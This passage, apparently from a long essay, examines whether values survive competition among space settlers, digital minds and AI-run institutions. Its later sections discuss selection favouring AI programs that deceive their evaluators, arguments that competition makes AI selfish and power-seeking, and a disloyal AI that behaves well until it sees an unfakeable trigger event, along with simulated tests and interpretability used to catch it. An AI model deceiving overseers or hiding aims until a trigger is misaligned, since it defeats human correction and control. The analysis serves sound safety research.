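These figures are for the 30-gram replicator. With the 500-ton version, the fusion launch would need over 11,000 years of the swarm's output, still very little compared with the length of the voyage. On arrival, each probe builds a swarm around a local star and launches more probes at every other star in that galaxy. Nearly every reachable star would then be within two or three generations of the original builders.

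With so few generations, selection has little time to act. Suppose two groups start with equal numbers, and one of them grows slightly faster in every generation. The faster group's share of the total would be:

| Advantage per generation | After 2 generations | After 30 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 57% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 50.7% | 99.995% |
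| One part in a trillion | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Crossing the Milky Way in ten-light-year hops takes roughly ten thousand generations, while a probe that stops every billion years to regain speed goes through thirty. Even a 10 per cent advantage makes little difference over two generations, and Shulman's trillionth makes no noticeable difference over ten thousand. The arguments from few generations and from a tiny handicap therefore support each other, and either might be enough alone.

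Armstrong and Sandberg add that a civilisation expanding their way would be easier to control centrally and more likely to keep the same motives in all its colonies.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, at the greatest distance, about 30.7 antimatter probes must set out for one to survive the dust and arrive, which they round up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. With ten times as much dust, it would be 30.7 to the tenth power, or about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. Settlers could reduce this to 30.7 per hop by making the trip in ten hops, but each hop would add a generation. More dust would therefore make Hanson's picture somewhat more accurate, though ten generations are still very few.

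Direct launch also doesn't prevent selection before the launch. The groups with the most resources on launch day may be those that saved for it and spent little on comfort, and their values might already differ from everyone else's.

### How much would a fast settler burn?

Sandberg's race paper helps to show how much of the universe such a race might use up. Suppose a group can turn matter entirely into launch energy. It makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and uses the rest to launch them. Their speed is then

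v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The last column below ignores the expansion of the universe.

| Share of matter made into probes | Speed | Delay behind light over a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% of light speed | 155 million years |
| 10% | 99.5% | 5 million years |
| 1% | 99.995% | 50,000 years |

A group that burns 99 per cent of its launch budget instead of 90 per cent gains only half a percentage point of speed, which hardly changes how far its settlers can go. But it arrives almost 5 million years earlier, which is enough to claim a galaxy before a rival does.

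Launching probes can take few resources compared with what the probes could reach. Sandberg considers probes so fast that their energy is 100 million times their energy at rest. To launch them, a civilisation would first have to gather matter from a region about 464 times as wide as it would need for probes at 87 per cent of light speed. One solar system could supply the slower launch, while the faster one would use about 100 million solar systems, or roughly a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, to reach billions of galaxies.

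Probes made of ordinary matter would hit a limit much sooner. At about 99.7 per cent of light speed, collisions with interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron. Shielding or a slimmer shape could raise the limit, but not indefinitely.

Sandberg concludes that an expansion would use only a very small share of the resources it could reach, with two exceptions. Settlers might send huge numbers of probes through a region so dangerous that almost none survive. Or two groups might both reach the speed limit and then keep adding probes as "lottery tickets", each with some chance of arriving first, which could use up any amount of matter.

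*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the assumption that probes should coast. A probe could instead collect matter, copy itself and carry out research in flight, and so reach a galaxy as a fleet large enough to settle all of it at once. An inert probe that arrived 10,000 years earlier would have settled only a small part of a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way. The post predicts that competition between active probes would burn a large proportion of the reachable universe as rocket fuel, perhaps most of it.

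This would also bring back the generations of copying that direct launch had removed. A probe that copied itself throughout a billion-year flight could have millions of generations of descendants before landing, and those that used fuel best would pull ahead.

A commenter replied that the probe would have to accelerate everything it collected to its own speed, which takes a great deal of energy. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed requires about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy and shortens the journey by less than 1 per cent, so a 1 per cent detour to collect fuel would cancel the gain. The post's author answered that probes might stop so rarely that their average speed stayed above 90 per cent of light speed, and that they would then compete to make as few stops as possible. Selection would then favour long voyages with few stops, which is closer to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan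 than the post suggests. Probes might still copy themselves in flight if they could use the thin gas along their route.

### When caution slows a settler down

The Eudaimonians postpone everything they care about until the race is over. Jim Buhler, who wrote *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, doubts that everyone could do this. He acknowledges the expand-first strategy as an objection to his thesis and calls it the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". He cites Shulman's post as an example, though he finds the post far from conclusive. In a follow-up, he argues that the strategy works badly for people who want to prevent suffering.

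Buhler compares two groups that both value pleasure, but only one of them minds suffering. Suppose reckless expansion would create x units of suffering for every ten units of value. The group that minds suffering then has a "disvalue penalty" of x/10, which gives it a reason to slow down and take precautions. The other group's penalty is zero.

Some of those precautions can't wait until the race is over. If the fastest probes depend on simulated minds that suffer, the suffering happens during the race. A group that might meet hostile rivals has to prepare before it meets them. And a small error in a goal that mentions suffering might have far worse results than one in a goal about libraries, so people with that goal would want to check it more carefully before copying it across the universe. People who worry about suffering may also doubt that anyone should settle space, or consider it worse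 to cause suffering than to fail to prevent it.

They could join a faster group and try to make it more careful. Buhler expects this to fail, because they would slow the project down. Only those who didn't push very hard would keep their places.

Shulman's thread contains a partial answer. One commenter worried that failed probes might experience something like starvation. The reply was that probes are mostly engines, fuel and shielding and have little room for computation, so whatever they felt would be small compared with the lives that came later. This would reassure someone willing to weigh suffering against happiness, but not someone who refuses to cause suffering for the sake of a later benefit.

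The dispute is partly about how long the precautions would take. Suppose both civilisations travel at nearly the speed of light, the first to arrive at a star keeps it, and the Eudaimonians launch D years late. If the two home stars are s light-years apart, the Eudaimonians' share of the distant universe is about

½(1 − D/s)

The reason is that the Eudaimonians are closer to some galaxies than the Locusts are, but never by more than s light-years. With Shulman's distance of ten light-years, the shares are:

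| Eudaimonian delay | Their share |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Four days | About 49.95% |
| One year | 45% |
| Five years | 25% |
| Ten years or more | None |

So a civilisation that could easily carry some extra instructions might lose everything by spending ten years on an ethics review. But if the two civilisations started 100 million light-years apart, even a thousand-year review would reduce its share by only 0.0005 percentage points.

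Caution is therefore much more dangerous when the rival is nearby, and most dangerous when both groups start in the same solar system. This fits Buhler's view that, without an early lock-in, selection within a civilisation matters far more than selection between civilisations.

A cautious group can make up for a late start if it can travel faster. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a gain of about a billionth of the speed of light makes up for a delay of one year. A thousand-year delay would need a gain of a millionth. The cautious group would lose the nearest stars but could still win most of the distant ones, as long as it had the resources and neither side had reached the speed limit. Sandberg also suggests that rational rivals might all wait until their technology stopped improving, since later probes would overtake earlier ones. Cautious settlers could use that time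 for their precautions, but a weaker group would have a reason to launch early and in secret.

Precautions that a group has to repeat at every stop would take more time and resources than a single review before launch, especially if its colonies make thousands of stops. It also matters whether harmless technology can be as fast as the harmful kind. A commenter on Buhler's post compared the most advanced technology to a mountain summit. If many paths lead to the top, a group can avoid those that involve suffering, but if the only path involves suffering, groups that refuse it will lose to groups that take it.

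Nobody has good estimates for any of this, though another commenter guessed that the selection effect was fairly weak within civilisations and extremely weak between them. Buhler's objection seems strongest for groups that refuse to cause any suffering. It seems weakest for the Eudaimonians as Shulman describes them, because they would accept some harm during the race for the sake of many more good lives afterwards.

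### Fixed values and a smaller prize

The Eudaimonians succeed by copying their rivals' strategy. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a similar idea in a debate about AI. Suppose an AI with goals that humans don't share controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 per cent. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry together they should end up with 99 per cent of the influence. The essay credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

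Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson about his model in 1998, objected in a recent online discussion that the argument works only if the total prize is fixed. Settlers can shrink the prize by fighting over it. His example has two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends some of what it owns, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. If player A spends a and player B spends b, A ends up with

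(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

A does best by spending up to the point where spending slightly more would use up as much as it gained. The players are identical, so each spends the same amount, a quarter of a galaxy. They then split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to split it without a contest, each would have had a whole galaxy. The contest has used up a quarter of the two galaxies, even though neither player's values have changed.

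The loss depends on how large the prize is compared with what the players already own. If they were competing for a thousand galaxies, each would use up its entire half-galaxy, but together they would lose only about a thousandth of the total. The loss would be much larger if settlers repeated the contest at every stage of the expansion, each time for a prize about as large as their current territory.

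Others in the discussion thought that a small fraction of the available resources could launch a huge number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would gain little. Dai agreed that extra speed would eventually stop helping, but replied that settlers could still gain an advantage by sending more ships, including warships. This resembles Sandberg's lottery tickets. Sending more ships might use up a lot of resources if settlers can convert a star into energy quickly and always have another contested galaxy within range. It would matter much less if one early launch claimed nearly everything.

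Threats may be harder to copy than speed. In another of Dai's examples, A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, press a button or pass the button to B. Pressing it gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both sides. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

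B would press the button, because 60 per cent is better than 50. So for A, passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk. If A had valued B's victory at 0, as the Eudaimonians might value a victory for the Locusts, it would have pressed the button itself, with a 40 per cent chance of ruining both.

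Two civilisations that want resources for later use would both gain from an agreement not to race. The Locusts have much less reason to accept one, because they want only rapid expansion. Even willing partners would have to agree early. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce an agreement across very large distances, so settlers who leave without good ground rules could waste a great deal.

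## Digital minds competing with no one in charge

Shulman's Eudaimonians can put off everything they care about because the race ends when the unclaimed galaxies run out. In the fifth case, many digital minds live around one star and compete for work, energy and computing time, with no natural end to the competition. This could happen before the first probes leave or long after the frontier has moved on. The minds can copy themselves and edit the copies, and nobody has the power to forbid edits that make the copies more competitive.

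Suppose half of these minds spend all their income on copies and double their numbers in every round. The other half earn the same but spend a little on music, so they produce 1.9 minds for every 2 that their rivals produce. After 100 rounds, the music lovers make up 0.6 per cent of the population. (Real growth would stop long before a hundred doublings, but the shares change the same way if the total stays fixed.) A music lover could keep up by editing the taste for music out of its copies. The goal-guarding agent of the first case would refuse to do that, so its lineage would keep its values but shrink as a share of the population.

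### Traits that stop paying

Bostrom described a future of this kind in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined people uploading their minds (running them as software) and making many copies. Researchers then learn to separate a mind's faculties into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that has to do its accounts can rent a specialist arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own. More efficient competitors gradually displace uploads that insist on doing everything themselves. The economy could end up as a network of modules with no complete minds. If consciousness requires something like a complete mind, nobody would be left to enjoy what the economy produced.

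Even if the minds stay whole and conscious, they might lose most of what makes their lives worth living. Humour, love, games, art and conversation all take time, and the most competitive worker might be one that does dull, repetitive work without a break.

Bostrom argued that these traits may have been useful only in a particular environment, so the fact that natural selection gave them to humans doesn't show that they would be useful to digital minds. A witty talker or a good dancer advertises intelligence and health, which a potential mate or ally can't observe directly. If an employer can test a digital mind or inspect how it works, the mind gains little by being witty. The argument seems right about traits used for display, but less convincing about traits such as curiosity, which may help a mind do its job.

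Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits paid.

### Futures that nobody chooses

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi calls this kind of outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He compares this direction with what the most powerful actors would have done if they could have deliberately steered the world before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does a market or an election that somebody set up for a purpose. An evolutionary future can be good or bad under this definition.

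The rise of agriculture is Assadi's main precedent. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people couldn't coordinate across the world, and a band that turned down farming couldn't stop its neighbours from farming.

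Competition could shape the long-run future in a similar way if technology eventually stops improving. Industry overturned the way of life that farming had established, but if no more revolutions followed, the most competitive practices could remain dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what the competitors want. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve greater focus, more joy in their work or more fear of performing badly, and lose goals that no longer help them, much as whales lost their feet. This is the more serious threat to an original goal, because even if the minds later brought competition under control, they would decide what to do next based on the values it had given them.

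Recent history seems to count against this argument. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and the restrictions probably hold back their economies. Constitutions and religions last for centuries even when more competitive ones exist. Assadi replies that the present may be unusual. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can make choices that leave them less competitive. Technology also changes so fast that no practice has time to spread everywhere before conditions change. If growth and invention slow down, selection will have more time to work. It could also work much faster on digital minds, since a generation might last only an afternoon.

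### Three ways to stop the race

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage.

A world government, meaning one with a monopoly on force over all of civilisation, could ban edits that give digital minds a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. It would also have to last, because if it ruled for a million years and then broke up into competing states, competition could still shape most of the future.

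Strong multilateral coordination doesn't require a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Digital minds might similarly agree not to tamper with one another's taste for music and to inspect one another's copies. But violations could be harder to detect than in Alanya, where fishers could see who was in the wrong spot, because a mind might make a million edited copies in private.

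Rivals may also find it hard to commit to a deal. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the disputed resources, but it might then use its gains to demand the rest. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", machines that both sides jointly build to enforce such a deal. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with them.

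A 2015 programming contest showed how hard that can be. Contestants had to write nuclear disarmament inspection software that looked honest to expert judges but passed fake warheads as real. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material could count as a warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi finds this unconvincing, because systems built like today's neural networks may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains.

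A group with a strong defensive advantage can ignore its competitors because they can't take what it has. Assadi treats Shulman's expand-first strategy as an example of this. Some hunter-gatherers, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Minds that rent space on the same computers would be much easier to reach than a remote island, so they would have to find a safe place before they could ignore their competitors. By then, the music lovers in the illustration might be a tiny minority.

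### A lower bound

From these conditions Assadi derives a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. Let E be an evolutionary future, and let N be the situation in which none of the three conditions holds. An evolutionary future can't be less likely than an evolutionary future that arises from N, so

P(E) ≥ P(N) × P(E | N)

The vertical bar means "given that". The bound needs the premise that competition always produces an evolutionary future when nothing stops it, which makes P(E | N) equal to 1. P(N) then breaks down into three factors:

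P(E) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the other two)

Someone who puts these at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 should think an evolutionary future is at least 15 per cent likely, because the product is 0.15. The figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi adds that the estimate has to come down if humanity might die out or lose control to AI first. A 20 per cent chance of that would reduce 15 per cent to 12.

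Competition without any of the three safeguards might not produce an evolutionary future. It might lead somewhere that many people would have chosen anyway, or the minds' goals might make no difference to how much they earn, so that selection would not change those goals. If such competition produced an evolutionary future only 70 per cent of the time, the original 15 per cent would fall to 10.5 per cent.

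Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a lot of confidence about how the world will develop. The formula supports this less strongly than it first appears, because someone who thinks each safeguard is 80 per cent likely, even if the others fail, gets a minimum of only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But it would be odd to stay that confident after each failure. A world too distrustful to form a common government would probably also struggle to keep treaties, so the second factor should usually be larger than it would be on its own. With factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the minimum is 5 per cent.

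### Programs that design their successors

Assadi's argument doesn't predict which minds would win. That requires a model of what happens when minds design their own successors, and Harris (2026) provides one in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and random, and later mutations can reverse them, whereas a program can design a successor that barely resembles it. Harris therefore represents the possibilities as an infinite tree, which starts from one program and branches into every successor it might design, then every successor those might design, and so on, with no line of descent returning to an earlier point.

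Each program has a fitness, which is the amount of computing resources that its descendants receive. The abundance of program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

- yₘ(t) is the abundance of a possible parent, m, in generation t.
- fₘ is the parent's fitness.
- Qₙₘ is the probability that the successor it designs is n.
- Σₘ means adding up the results for all possible parents.

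A program's share of the population is its abundance divided by the total abundance of all programs. Harris assumes that humans control fitness by deciding which programs get computing power, but the equation works the same way whoever or whatever decides. With no one in charge, a mind's fitness would depend on how much computing power it could earn or seize.

The model doesn't guarantee that fitness rises over time. If every program designs exactly one possible successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, there are no alternatives to select between, and fitness could fall all the way to zero. In the Price equation, the covariance term is zero and the transmission term is negative.

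High fitness now can also be a poor guide to success later. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, the first lineage is three times as large as the second. After three generations, the first still has 3 programs, while the second has 4. Harris calls a lineage's average growth factor per generation over the very long run its lineage exponent. Here the exponents are 1 and 2, so the second lineage takes over.

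### Why locked copies win

Fitness does have to rise if we also assume that it has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies.

Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2 and designs bad successors, so that every later design has a fitness of 1. Without locking, average fitness falls to 1 after a generation and stays there. Now suppose each unlocked program has a 10 per cent chance of producing a locked copy. Starting from one unit of the first program, the population develops like this:

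| Generation | Locked copies of the first program | All other programs | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 102.4 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

The bad designs never improve. The locked copies simply outgrow them, and the population moves back towards the best design it has ever had.

The general proof works similarly. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2, η is still 10 per cent, and the threshold is just below the maximum, at 1.9. Locked programs above the threshold multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation. The rest of the population multiplies by at most 1.9. Programs at or below the threshold have a fitness of at most 1.9. An unlocked program above it might have a fitness of 2, but at least a tenth of its offspring join the locked group, so it adds at most 1.8 to the rest. The locked group therefore takes over. The same reasoning works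 for any threshold closer to 2, so almost the whole population ends up with a fitness very close to the maximum.

If fitness has no ceiling, this can fail. Exceptionally fit new programs may keep appearing, each outgrowing all earlier locked copies and then designing mostly useless successors. Harris shows that programs with zero fitness could then repeatedly make up almost all of the unlocked population. The model also treats abundance as a continuous quantity, so even an extremely unlikely design counts as present in a tiny amount. A real population might never produce that design, or might lose its only copy by accident.

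Locking a copy, like error-checking the probe in the second case, removes variation within its lineage but leaves selection between lineages. If the music lovers lock themselves at a fitness of 1.9 and their rivals do so at 2, the music lovers' share still shrinks to 0.6 per cent after 100 rounds, even though they love music as much as ever.

However, the theorem is about fitness, and many different programs could share the highest fitness. If a taste for music didn't reduce fitness, music lovers could survive alongside everyone else. Harris's lock also freezes the entire program. A lineage that protected only its goal file and kept improving its methods might become fitter than one that locked everything, but the model doesn't separate goals from methods.

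### When fitness and usefulness come apart

Harris also works out what happens to utility, meaning how much good the programs do for humans, under locking and with a ceiling on fitness. He assumes that utility is the sum of the programs' separate contributions. If the average contribution of programs with a given fitness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, expected utility settles at its value for the fittest programs. That value could be low, because the population moves towards the fittest programs even if they neglect people and moderately fit programs serve people well.

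The result fails if a single program can do unlimited harm, because expected utility can then be catastrophic even if the share of bad programs shrinks towards zero.

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that the two evolve independently. If the best reachable capability is worth 10 and the best reachable deception is worth 3, the highest reachable fitness is 13, and a program reaches it only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible. Selection therefore drives the population towards both. An honest program with a capability of 10 multiplies only 77 per cent as fast per generation as an equally capable but fully deceptive one.

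He suggests using objective tests, instead of human judgement, to decide which programs reproduce. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. If no one is in charge, no one can impose such a test on everyone, and a mind that sells its work may profit from deceiving its customers.

The model leaves out a lot, as Harris acknowledges. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances, merge their code or adjust their designs to what their rivals are doing. Two of Assadi's three safeguards, a world government and multilateral coordination, depend on minds doing at least some of these things.

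### Would selection make them selfish?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects natural selection to make AI systems selfish. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), as summarised in Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, he argues that AI systems already meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because the systems differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Natural selection typically produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or is returned, and Hendrycks doubts that these will apply to machines far more capable than we are. He expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality.

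The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. They argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent decides who reproduces. As long as people control which AI systems get built and released, those systems are domesticated, and the selectors' wishes have a large influence on what evolves. That doesn't make the systems safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and could build lethal machines for their armies.

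They add that AI development fits the Darwinian pattern poorly in other ways. Developers borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of making small changes. Harris's tree allows for large redesigns but not for borrowing.

Competition between companies could still undermine the breeders' control. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers demand it, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that even hostile states have no use for machines that would turn on their makers. This argument is good for dangers that customers or governments can see, but weaker for AI systems whose faults are hard to detect. Boudry and Friederich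 point out that breeders succeeded for centuries without knowing about DNA, but also that breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

A system might also understand what its makers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich object that it would have a reason to do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument seems circular. Harris's model suggests a way round this, because deception spreads in it when evaluators reward it, even if no program cares about its own survival. Boudry and Friederich could answer that evaluators would notice the trend and start selecting against it. Whether they would notice depends on how good the deception is, and selection keeps improving it.

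Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks about what would happen with no one in charge. They accept that selfish and dominant machines would be likely if AI systems escaped human control over their copying, or "went feral", and competed for resources over many generations. Boudry reports that, through their collaboration, he came to take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich came to worry less about evolution as a source of selfish AI. Their remaining dispute with Hendrycks is mainly about whether ordinary commercial competition would also produce selfish and dominant machines.

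Boudry and Friederich also argue that intelligent machines free of human control might still escape blind selection by planning their own evolution, and ask why a superintelligence would submit to such a clumsy process. It might have no choice. A mind can plan its own successors but not its rivals', and selection acts on the differences between them. The people who lived through the spread of farming were intelligent and could plan too. Foresight would let competing minds avoid an evolutionary future only if they could also coordinate or defend themselves, which are among Assadi's conditions.

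An original goal could also disappear without selfishness replacing it. Bostrom's tireless workers might be obliging, and spaniels have lost many of a wolf's inclinations without becoming more ruthless. Domestication does leave some old drives in place. Boudry notes that dogs still sometimes bite and cattle still resist slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. But breeders could select only from the animals they had, whereas someone editing digital minds could look for an unwanted drive and delete it.

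## One dominant power that hands its constitution to machines

Selection among digital minds would stop if someone could forbid the edits that help a mind win. In the sixth case, a single institution can do this because it governs Earth with no military or economic rival. Its founders want their constitution to outlast them. The first article might, for example, promise every inhabited place a free public library. Earlier governments relied on people to keep such promises, but people die, change their minds and stage coups, so this institution gives the job to AI systems.

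Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such an arrangement could last an extremely long time. They focus on whether it is feasible and discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to do it.

### Three claims and their assumptions

The argument consists of three claims, all of which assume that artificial general intelligence exists:

1. It will be possible to preserve very detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
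2. With enough investment, it will be feasible to build AI-run institutions that very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something outside stops them or the values themselves imply that they should stop.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

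The first claim relies on digital error correction, which also protected the library probe's goal file. The AI doesn't have to be superintelligent, though the authors allow for a delay between the first human-level AI and one stable enough for this job.

The second claim also depends on solving the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended. Nobody has solved it, and Finnveden and his co-authors accept that we know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people. But they argue that the founders would face a relatively easy version, because human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban unaligned competitors, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years studying a single mind before trusting it.

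The machine's values wouldn't have to match the founders' perfectly. If each human generation passes on 99 per cent of what the founders cared about, 37 per cent is left after a hundred generations. A machine that captured only 90 per cent at the start, and then kept it, would retain more than the humans after eleven generations.

If the alignment problem can't be solved, or isn't solved in time, the authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. They don't discuss whether that world would be stable, but it might be, since an AI that had escaped its makers' control could use many of the same methods to preserve its own goal. So a failure of alignment would prevent the founders from preserving their values, but it wouldn't show that values can't last.

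The third claim assumes that the institution is already dominant. The paper argues only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one.

### Judges, workers and supervisors

A written constitution can't settle questions that its writers never considered. The Bible is a long text, but we can't ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about the moral problems raised by new technology. The institution could instead store a mind, such as an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders and could consult a large archive about them.

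Suppose that after ten thousand years citizens load texts straight into memory instead of reading, and it is unclear whether the first article still requires libraries. A stored mind that knew why the founders wanted libraries could answer, but it would also preserve any confusion in their thinking. Emulated founders may also come into conflict, because copies of one person may each care most about their own happiness. That is one reason Finnveden and his co-authors concentrate on AI systems designed for the purpose.

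A judge that sat for ten thousand years would keep learning, and its values might drift as it learned. The institution can avoid this by starting a fresh copy of the original judge for each difficult case. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an AI which modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct is practically certain to go wrong, because every change carries its own risk. At a risk of one in a million per change, we should expect a thousand failures. A fresh judge is always one step from the original, however late the case arises, so these risks don't accumulate unless the institution keeps replacing its judges with better designs.

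Someone still has to tell the fresh judge about the last ten thousand years, and the briefing could decide the verdict. One proposed remedy is to start many copies of the judge and give them the evidence in different orders. The copies could then compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief others. If the verdict depends on which argument a judge heard first, the judges should see that as a fault.

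The institution can also use the original judge to check better-informed versions of the same judge. The original hears a faithful summary of what its successor now wants. If the original is confident that the successor has broken a rule the original never wanted broken, the institution treats this as drift. This gives the original a veto, and it may reject a good conclusion because it hasn't learned enough to see why it is right. Someone from the year 1000 might reject religious freedom in this way, even after hearing a fair summary of it.

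Most work doesn't need a judge. Ordinary AI workers could be motivated to do whatever the judges would recommend, and the institution could frequently reset them to a well-tested state. Frequent resets would give each worker little time to drift, but they would also erase what it had learned. A library assistant might lose very little if the institution wiped its memory every evening, but an engineer reset that often would be useless on a thirty-year project.

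Resetting might also wrong the workers. Finnveden and his co-authors say that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They think it may be possible to design minds that the methods wouldn't harm. They analyse the methods partly because unscrupulous founders might use them anyway.

Majority votes deal with random drift. Suppose nine workers with slightly different histories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted in a way that changes their decision. The majority will be wrong about once in 1,100 decisions, though voting takes nine times as much computing. But votes make systematic drift worse. If an argument has a 60 per cent chance of corrupting each worker that hears it, it will corrupt a majority of nine workers 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 workers about 98 per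 cent of the time.

One proposed solution to that problem is to use supervisors that have seen less. An AI engineer might spend years on a new reactor while copies of it that have spent far less time on the subject approve or reject every new design. The supervisors can't judge the value of everything the engineer does, but they may be able to prevent a catastrophe. This will slow research, and the supervisors will sometimes have to choose between blocking an idea they don't understand and trusting the engineer.

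Supervisors also need to know what loyalty consists of. They could check each worker's values against their own understanding of the constitution, but small differences in interpretation might grow into conflicts. The paper favours having a central group of judges interpret the constitution. Supervisors would then check whether workers can predict the judges' answers and want to follow them. Predictions have a clear right answer, and a loyal worker that can't predict the answer will ask. But corrupted judges could mislead everyone, so the paper suggests several independent sources of interpretation, which would settle their disagreements before anyone acted.

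### Catching a disloyal machine

An AI that wanted to undermine the institution would try to look loyal. To test it, the institution could place copies of it in thousands of simulated situations, including staged crises in which it seemed to hold the decisive position. If the testers are at least as capable as the AI, they should notice any clue that could reveal the test to the AI.

This defence has a gap, because some events are easy to recognise but practically impossible to fake, such as someone producing the factors of an enormous number. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw such an event, and no simulation would show it one. The institution would have to supervise its systems closely whenever such an event occurred, or read their intentions directly.

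Reading an AI's intentions is still very hard. The authors mention a team at OpenAI that, with a lot of work, understood a small part of one neural network in detail. They hope that many copies of a human-level AI could do the same for a whole network, and think it more likely than not that a patient institution could develop highly transparent systems. With such tools, a supervisor could detect that a worker's goals had changed without hearing the argument that changed them.

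### Arguments that nobody may hear

A piece of information might change the values of every system that learns it, or leave the judges divided however carefully the institution briefed them. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the institution could then choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it wasn't the best. It could also build weak AI systems that recognise such information and keep it from everyone else.

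A more fearful institution could stop all philosophical inquiry. Even an incoherent set of values might then survive, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. The most fearful institution could also stop technological progress, to prevent situations the founders hadn't considered. If it did this too early, it couldn't leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

This is the least attractive part of the proposal, and it also limits what the argument establishes. The authors acknowledge that all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually reach similar conclusions, for example because there are moral facts to discover. In that case, institutions could stabilise many different sets of values only by refusing to pursue certain questions. The authors hope that few would do so.

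An institution could try to block every change except those it had endorsed in advance, such as the results of votes or moral reflection. It would then have to distinguish being persuaded from being corrupted, which the judges were already struggling to do. "AGI and Lock-in" concedes that its methods can suppress both kinds of change, but still considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

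### Disasters, rebels and emigrants

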